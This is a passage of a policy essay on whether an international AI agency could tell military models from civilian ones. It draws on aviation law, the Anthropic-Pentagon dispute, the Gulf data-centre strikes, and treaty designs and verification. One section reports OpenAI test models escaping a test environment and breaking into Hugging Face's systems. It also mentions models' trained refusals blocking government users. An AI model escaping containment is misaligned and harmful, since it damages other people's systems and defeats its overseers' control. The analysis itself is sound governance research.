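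The next stage is the model's capabilities, which become harder to classify as the model improves. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. Long-term planning is useful to both armies and companies. Capabilities are also uncertain. A missile has a known range, but developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and armed forces usually test in secret. If Hickey is right, sorting models by capability has become harder since 2024, because models have become much more general.

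A model's purpose is easier to see once it is part of a larger system. Hickey rates distinguishability as high for hardware and medium for software. The paper's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that worked against short-range and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. These limits helped the United States show Russia that the system was meant to defend against Iran. Observers can't infer the purpose of a general-purpose model in this way unless its operator connects it to specialised equipment.

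Models also change how well governments can observe one another. They make false text and images easier to produce, but they help analysts combine satellite pictures with radio and other data. Hickey does not claim to know which effect will be larger.

Finally, at deployment, how easily military and civilian models can be told apart depends on how specialised each version is and how much civilian progress carries over to military use. Hickey describes the second factor as a ratio. If a 10% improvement in civilian capability produces a 9% improvement in military capability, the ratio is 0.9, and a ratio close to 1 means the two are hard to separate. There is no agreed way to measure either percentage, so the ratio is mainly useful for thinking about the problem.

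In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio of military to civilian use was low, because models were too unreliable for many military jobs and developers earned their money mainly from civilian customers. By contrast, the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor had received up to 95% of its revenue from the military or NASA. The argument about reliability has since weakened considerably, as models have improved and armed forces have started to use them.

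Hickey's ratings are one person's judgement, not the results of trial inspections, but the general pattern is still plausible. Outsiders can learn most about a model's purpose from the finished system and least from the materials that went into it, and the model already exists by the time the system is finished.

### One model in four deployments

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the example threshold in the IAIO plan. Four operators then run the same weights. One offers a chatbot to the public, one summarises patients' records in a hospital, one plans deliveries for a defence ministry, and one suggests targets on a classified military network. The table applies three tests to these deployments and to the model during training.

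| Case | Who built it | Training computation | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Civil | 10²⁶ | Civil |
| Hospital records | Civil | 10²⁶ | Civil |
| Ministry logistics | Civil | 10²⁶ | Military, though arguable |
| Targeting tool | Civil | 10²⁶ | Military |
| During training | Civil | Rising to 10²⁶ | No use yet |

If the class depends on who built the model, all four deployments are civil because a private company built it. This test is simple and gives an answer before training begins, but it is harder to apply if army engineers train the targeting tool further and the government says they have built a new system. If the company trained the model on 10 trillion words, engineers who added a billion words of military text would have contributed only one ten-thousandth of the text, but they might have changed the model's behaviour in the respects that matter most.

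Training computation is almost the same for all four deployments. The engineers' extra training would raise it by about 0.01%, far too little for a threshold to separate them. Training computation is a rough measure of a model's capability, so it is useful for deciding which developers need a licence, but it doesn't show the model's purpose. A small image-recognition model that guides an attack drone might fall far below the threshold and still be plainly military.

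A use test separates the deployments. The chatbot and the hospital are civil, and the targeting tool is military. The logistics system is probably military too, since it works for the armed forces, although the ministry's supplier could say that delivery software is the same whoever buys it. The hospital would be harder to classify if it belonged to the army. These cases are no harder than a troop charter. The serious gap is in the last row of the table, because a model in training has no users and so no use to test.

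*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower test based on how a system behaves. A military system would need closer oversight if it depends on modern AI methods that bring their own risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and the AI helps to choose targets or advises on lethal force. Of the four deployments, only the targeting tool would clearly qualify. The test is a good way to identify the most dangerous military systems, and a government could not avoid it by keeping a human nominally in charge. But it does not cover a model that an army uses to break into foreign computers without killing anyone, or a base model that nobody has yet connected to a weapon.

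### Commercial models in military service

American agencies have already used Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, in most of these ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of how the government came to use it.

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. Anthropic's rules for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

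A special government version such as Claude Gov is not a reliable marker of military use. Defence agencies had used Claude before Claude Gov existed, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government, including Congress and the courts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Civilian agencies can therefore also need permissions that the public does not have.

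Other armed forces have adapted models without being the developer's customers. A list of military AI systems by Simmons-Edler and colleagues includes Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both build on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta published for anyone to download. The list records both as demonstrations, so it is evidence that armies can convert such models, but not that they depend on them.

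### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

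On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to end all business with the company.

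Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. The government had originally argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to models it had supplied for national security systems, but the court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

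On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a continuing military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Judge Neomi Rao had raised a similar concern at the hearing in May, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

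The appeals court's ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

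The courts disagreed about the law and about how much to trust the government's reasons, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its contract. But it decides how to train the model, and the effects of that training remain in the weights after delivery. A commercial developer can therefore influence a military deployment that it has no access to. Classing the deployment as military would not remove any fault introduced by the developer's training.

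The limits Anthropic defended did not follow the civil-military boundary either. They allowed offensive cyber operations, which are military or intelligence work, and prohibited mass surveillance, which a civilian police agency could also carry out. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military use, and it would probably object at least as strongly to an international agency having one.

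### The break-in at Hugging Face

Models can also cause harm before they have a civil or military customer to classify them by. In the Hugging Face incident on Lee's list, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

The models had no outside user, such as a hospital or an army. An unfinished aircraft has no mission either, but it cannot yet fly and endanger others. A model under evaluation can already act on other people's computers if its developer's barriers fail.

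A defender of the use test could answer that a company's own testing is civil by default, just as an aircraft not used in military, customs or police services is civil on the predominant reading of Article 3. That default would bring the OpenAI evaluation under a civilian agency. It would not cover the same evaluation if a defence ministry ran it with its own copy of the weights, even though the damage to Hugging Face could be identical.

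A government could also easily rebut the default. Armed forces want to know whether a model can attack computer networks, so a government could describe a company's test of that ability as defence research and remove it from the agency's authority. Inspectors would then have to judge the test's purpose, though its content would look much the same whether it was civil or military.

### Contracts, networks and access logs

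The best reply to these objections is that an agency could sort deployments instead of weights, because deployments leave much more evidence. A contract names the customer and the permitted uses. A classified network is separate from the public internet, and its users need security clearances. Access logs can record which account used a model, when, and how much. The agency could identify a chatbot with a million public users as civil without inspecting any military network.

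American practice supports this reply. After the first rulings in the Anthropic dispute, MeriTalk reported in April 2026 that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. This rule separates uses of a single model, and both the government and the contractors had to assume that people could follow it. Anthropic had also set separate usage policies for the Pentagon's suppliers and for commercial customers. The clearest deployments, such as a hospital's records system and a targeting tool on a classified network, may be no harder to classify than an airliner and a fighter.

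The boundary is less clear when a model helps to make something else. The California court noted that contractors sell products containing Claude, or created with its help, to the government. If an engineer uses Claude to write navigation software for a civilian drone, and the company later sells the same software to the army, the original work is neither purely civil nor purely military, whatever the sales contract says. An "any lawful use" clause also removes much of the evidence, because a contract that permits every lawful use does not show what the customer is doing.

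Evidence of how a model is used may also be hidden from outsiders. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If the developer cannot check how an army uses its model, a foreign inspector is unlikely to get better access. The army can tell its own deployments apart, but Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability by whether other states can.

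*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Sharing records of the cluster's chips, network traffic and workloads could help an inspector check a declaration, but the records could also show how quickly a country can put computing power to new uses and which sites do national security work. This risk grows as analysis improves, because a rival can store the records and study them later with more capable AI. The inspected state then shares less, which leaves the inspector less certain, and the inspector's government asks for more access.

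Cryptography might break part of this cycle by making it possible to prove a specific fact about how chips were used without revealing the rest. Daley cites work that measured and reduced how much other information leaked in six limited checking tasks, but regards it as conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Even if it does, proving that a training run stayed below a certain size is much easier than proving what the finished model is for.

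Contracts and logs are also no help with published or stolen weights. An army can copy the weights onto its own computers without signing a contract, and the developer's logs won't record how the army uses them.

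## Rules an AI agency could apply to military models

Even if an agency cannot reliably tell military models from civilian ones, its treaty could limit the harm that military models do to civilians. Aviation suggests three ways to do this. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes a fourth, which is to apply binding rules to every model above a certain level of capability.

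| Design | Origin | What the agency sees | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due regard duty | Inference from Article 3(d) | Each state's safety rules and incident notices | The military models themselves |
| Base model rules | Inference from military aircraft built from airliners | The training and testing of every base model | Later military training and use |
| Ban on attacks | Inference from Article 3 bis | Damage to protected civilian systems | All military models |
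| Capability threshold | Stauffacher's proposal | Every model above the threshold, whoever runs it | Less capable models, including many in weapons |

### A due regard duty for military AI

A treaty could exempt military models from the agency's standards but oblige governments to consider civilian safety when they train, test or use them. An AI treaty could avoid the patchwork of national rules that Article 3(d) has produced by naming a few minimum duties:

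- A state tests models that can attack computers only on networks with no connection to the internet.
- It protects the weights of its military models against theft, to an agreed standard.
- It tells the agency promptly if a model or its weights escape its control and could harm civilians.

The research organisation RAND has already defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company had reached even level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

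The agency could compare states' rules, recommend better ones and pass warnings to hospitals, banks and other civilian operators. It would have no right to examine a military model or enter a base.

Armies have reasons to contain their models, since an escaped model could damage their own country's systems or let an enemy learn how it works. They have much less reason to report an escape, because a government that reports one admits that it has such a model and may have to pay for the damage.

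The agency could make reporting easier by asking governments for less detail. When a navy closes an area for a missile test, its notice gives pilots the place and time but does not describe the missile. An AI notice could tell civilian operators the signs of an intrusion and which software to repair, without describing the model. But a government that doesn't report an intrusion by its military's model will often go undetected. A navy that fires without warning is likely to be found out, because pilots and controllers are watching the area, but a hospital may never learn whose model broke into its computers.

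This design would work best for governments that want to avoid accidents but lack a common standard. Like Article 3(d), it would do little to restrain a government that accepts the risk.

### How the FAA certifies military aircraft built from airliners

An agency could instead regulate every base model and exempt only the changes a military makes to it afterwards. Aviation has a working example in military aircraft based on airliners. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker comes from the Boeing 767, and the Navy's P-8, which hunts submarines, comes from the Boeing 737.

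The KC-46 went through three stages:

1. Boeing designed a new version of the 767 with a cargo door, extra fuel tanks, and the wiring and plumbing that a tanker needs. The FAA checked the changes against civil safety rules and approved the design in December 2017.
2. Boeing added the refuelling equipment and military electronics. The FAA approved this modification in September 2018.
3. The Air Force tested the aircraft for its military job and gave its own approval.

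For some military equipment, the FAA finds only that the aircraft can carry it safely and does not have to judge whether the equipment works. The Air Force accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019 despite known faults in the cameras that help the crew guide the refuelling boom. On the P-8, the Navy decides whether crews may drop torpedoes.

The FAA certifies some military aircraft based on civil designs because the armed forces want it to. American law does not require this, but an aircraft that keeps to a civil design can share parts, maintenance data and safety experience with hundreds of airliners. The FAA does not certify fighters, and once a certified aircraft is in service, the Air Force or Navy decides how to fly it and when to ground it.

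### Applying the same division to base models

Under an AI version of this arrangement, national regulators would check the computing power, security and test results of every base model, including one that a defence ministry trained itself. The agency would set the standards and audit the regulators. An army could then move a certified model onto a classified network and train it further without the agency seeing what it did there.

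The IAIO plan already comes close to this design for companies' models, which its formal definition treats as civilian even if an army later uses them. The design would also cover models that a state builds for its own forces, until they are adapted for military use.

The certificate would be a less reliable guide to the finished system for an AI model than for an aircraft. Engineers can calculate how a refuelling boom affects a 767's weight and balance, and the rest of the aircraft stays much as it was. If an army retrains a model to remove its refusals, the regulator's original tests may become a poor guide to how the model behaves.

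The FAA's limited check on military equipment suggests a partial remedy. After adapting a model, an army's own staff could repeat the safety tests run on the base model, such as whether it tries to leave its test environment. They would report only whether the adapted model passed, without disclosing its military capabilities. A government could still lie about the result, but it would have to decide whether to run the tests.

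Negotiators would also have to decide how much adaptation makes a new base model. They could adapt the EU guidelines for civilian firms, under which a firm that modifies another's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The rule would cover a ministry that largely retrains a model but not one that removes the model's refusals with far less computation.

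Aviation is a better precedent for dividing the technical work of certification than for making certification compulsory. The Air Force chose civil certification for an aircraft that resembles an airliner, and it dealt with its own country's regulator. A treaty that required certification of a ministry's secret base model would be closer to one that required civil certification of a fighter. The requirement is much easier to defend for models that companies build, and most of the general-purpose models that armies now use seem to start as company models.

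### A ban on attacking civilian systems

Article 3 bis restrains armed forces by protecting civil aircraft from attack. An equivalent AI rule would forbid states to attack certain civilian systems, such as a data centre that runs a hospital's model, whether with a missile or with a model that breaks into computers. The agency would investigate after an attack and hear complaints from the states affected, without ever needing to examine a military model.

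The rule would probably add most in peacetime. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure. A treaty could make the norm binding and give a victim somewhere to take its case. The victim would still have to prove who was responsible, which is harder after a computer intrusion than after a missile attack.

A ban would also conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that Hatz (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Under this proposal, a state would hesitate to seek dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needs. A treaty that protected every commercial data centre would weaken that threat. If it protected only data centres that were not being used to seek such dominance, governments would have to agree on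 which ones those were.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon said that the two sites were "directly struck" and that a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's statement and the first news reports are from early March, although Stauffacher dates the strikes to June.

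*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. According to the digital rights group SMEX, Iran damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. Civil society groups also reported that American and Israeli forces had struck at least two data centres in Tehran.

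A truce on 8 April suspended the attacks, but Iran claimed another strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain in July. International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) reports that Bahrain said it had intercepted that attack and that Amazon had not confirmed any damage. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, which were damaged in the earlier attacks, and Amazon told customers that some data stored only there was permanently lost.

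Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, which suggests that Iran did not know what the computers were being used for. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis written in March, found no public evidence that any military was using them. The Pentagon does buy cloud services from Amazon, but its contractors must normally keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises.

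Iran had a plausible reason to suspect data centres in general. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Such systems need a lot of computing power, and some of it could come from commercial data centres. But Iran has not shown that these three data centres served its enemies' forces.

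### Why shared data centres are hard to protect

The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects. A data centre loses that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. It must be in military use, or about to be. As Just Security explains, a contract between its owner and an army is not enough, and neither is having trained an army's model there in the past. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

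If an army runs its targeting model in a data centre that also serves banks, the whole building can become a lawful target. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the banks' servers when weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of such a building. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and it expects the attacker to look for a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against only the military servers.

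An AI treaty could follow Article 3 bis more closely and protect a data centre even if someone misuses it, just as a state may order a misused airliner to land but may not shoot it down. Armed forces are unlikely to accept this in wartime, because a state can usually wait for an airliner to leave, whereas a data centre might keep guiding missiles towards that state's cities.

A more realistic treaty would protect only data centres that serve no military customers. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to protect civilians might require states to physically separate military and civilian data centres. If operators separated them, the agency could certify the civilian ones and publish a list, and an attacker could no longer claim that it had been unable to tell the two apart.

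But this would be expensive. Cloud companies keep costs down by sharing computers among customers and moving work between sites. An army may also want to use the same buildings as other customers because they have the best chips. A certificate would be out of date as soon as an operator moved a military job into the building. If attackers ever found a certified data centre running a targeting model, they would have less reason to trust the rest of the list.

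### A capability threshold for every model

Stauffacher's proposal has three layers. Binding international rules would cover only extreme risks that cross borders, namely losing control of the most advanced systems and misusing them for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second layer, states would cooperate voluntarily on tests, documentation and incident reports. Each state would still decide everything else for itself, including deployment and government purchasing.

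The binding rules would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and have also shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The lower figure is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Experts would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold.

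The proposal neither exempts armed forces nor expressly covers them. Its principle is that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". On that principle, it would cover a defence ministry's model that met both conditions, but not a small model that guides a drone.

Stauffacher thinks banking is a closer precedent than aviation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and left other banks to national rules. The comparison is useful on state ownership, because the banks under common standards include several that the Chinese state controls. It is less useful for secret military projects, which don't show their records to regulators or seek business abroad as large banks already do.

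States would also dispute the boundary between the layers. "Military harm" could mean only catastrophic misuse, or any attack that kills people, even a lawful one. If states keep full discretion over deployment, an army could accept the rules on training and security but argue that its use of the finished model is a national matter.

Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold. The panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, so governments would have to extend it first or give the work to someone else.

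Older plans went further in covering state projects. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024, while acknowledging how much sovereignty states would have to give up. Stauffacher would leave powerful models under national control and regulate them, but under a plan like Baruch's no government could run a dangerous project of its own. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A country that is behind in AI could easily see a monopoly on frontier models the same way.

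Belfield's plan would put more pressure on governments than Stauffacher's because only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Military projects need these chips as much as companies do. But Belfield's detailed rules on notifying regulators and testing models are written for companies, so negotiators would have to extend them to ministries.

### What inspectors might learn

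The four designs would expose different secrets. A due regard duty would reveal little until something went wrong. Base model rules would show inspectors what an army's next model can do before the army adapts it. A published list of civilian data centres would expose some military sites by leaving them out. A capability threshold would reveal the most, because a government would have to disclose its largest secret projects, or at least how much computing power they used.

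One option is to have each state's own regulator, rather than foreign inspectors, test its military models. The FAA can examine an Air Force tanker because the FAA and the Air Force belong to the same government. A national AI regulator with security clearances could likewise test a military model and tell the international agency only that it had passed. The agency could judge the regulator's competence from its work on civilian models. This protects secrets well, but other governments would have to trust a regulator that answers to the state it is checking.

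Hatz's review suggests that such trust is hard to replace. Ding (2024) studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation during which each side risked exposing sensitive information. Tests of frontier models are probably among the more complex technologies.

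The other reply is to use checks that reveal very little. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit (2023) in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Suppose a government promises to leave 10,000 chips idle but secretly trains a model on 1,000 of them. If the auditor sends the puzzle to 50 chips at random, the chance of reaching at least one busy chip, and so catching the government, is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

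This would be a good way to verify a promise not to use chips. It would be much less useful in a commercial data centre, where most chips are busy for legitimate reasons, and it cannot find chips missing from the auditor's list. It is also still a proposal, and has not been tried against a government that wants to cheat. Daley's review of six limited checking tasks gives some evidence that cryptography can reduce leaks, but none of this work shows how to test a secret model's capabilities without learning about them.

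Checks of this kind would therefore help most with a capability threshold, but only with the part that counts computation. An agency might confirm that a military site had not trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the site had trained such a model, someone would still have to examine it.

### Moving work under state authority

A developer might also avoid the rules by having its government take over the project, or simply by describing the project as defence work. How much the developer would gain from this depends on how the rules are designed.

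| Design | What a developer gains from a military label |
|---|---|
| Due regard duty | It avoids licensing, testing and inspection |
| Base model rules | Nothing during training, but secrecy after adaptation |
| Ban on attacks | Nothing, and it may lose protection |
| Capability threshold | Nothing, unless the government hides the project |

A due regard duty is the most vulnerable to relabelling, since a government could call a civilian model military and swap detailed standards for a few general duties. Under a ban on attacks, civilian status would protect a data centre from missiles, so a government might instead hide military work among civilian customers and put them in danger.

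Some developers would have good reasons not to relabel their models as military. A company that moves its best model into a classified programme may need security clearances for its staff, and could lose foreign customers. A treaty could further discourage relabelling by borrowing the word "exclusively" from the EU AI Act, so that a company could claim the exemption for a model only by giving up all its civilian customers.

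That would deter a company that depends on commercial sales but not a government-funded project. Governments may take over frontier development for reasons unrelated to avoiding inspection. Belfield explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together, partly because the cost may exceed what most firms can afford. Depending on how much control governments had and what the models were for, the partnership might fall outside an agency that exempts state-built military systems. The agency could then lose authority over the most capable models.

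Base model rules and a capability threshold avoid this problem because they apply to ministries as well as companies. A government could still hide a project, but doing so would violate the treaty, whereas a broad military exemption would permit the project.

### What the United States and China said about human control

All four designs would depend heavily on the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue, due to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list did not specify whether the channel would cover military incidents. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of these items mentioned human control of military decisions.

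Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

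If a model chose the target for a single drone strike, the first version would require a human to take part, but the second might not. Neither version defines taking part. If one officer worked for 24 hours without a break to approve the roughly 1,000 targets that Buzatu mentions, the officer would have about 86 seconds for each.

Very little of the agreement Bessent described is in writing. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither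 side had explained how the understanding would work. When Joe Biden and Xi affirmed two years earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House at least included the statement in its published summary.

Human control would also do little about the accidents that a due regard duty is meant to prevent. An officer who approves every strike cannot stop a model from escaping during a test or a thief from copying its weights. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September is more relevant to those dangers, if they are willing to use it for military models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
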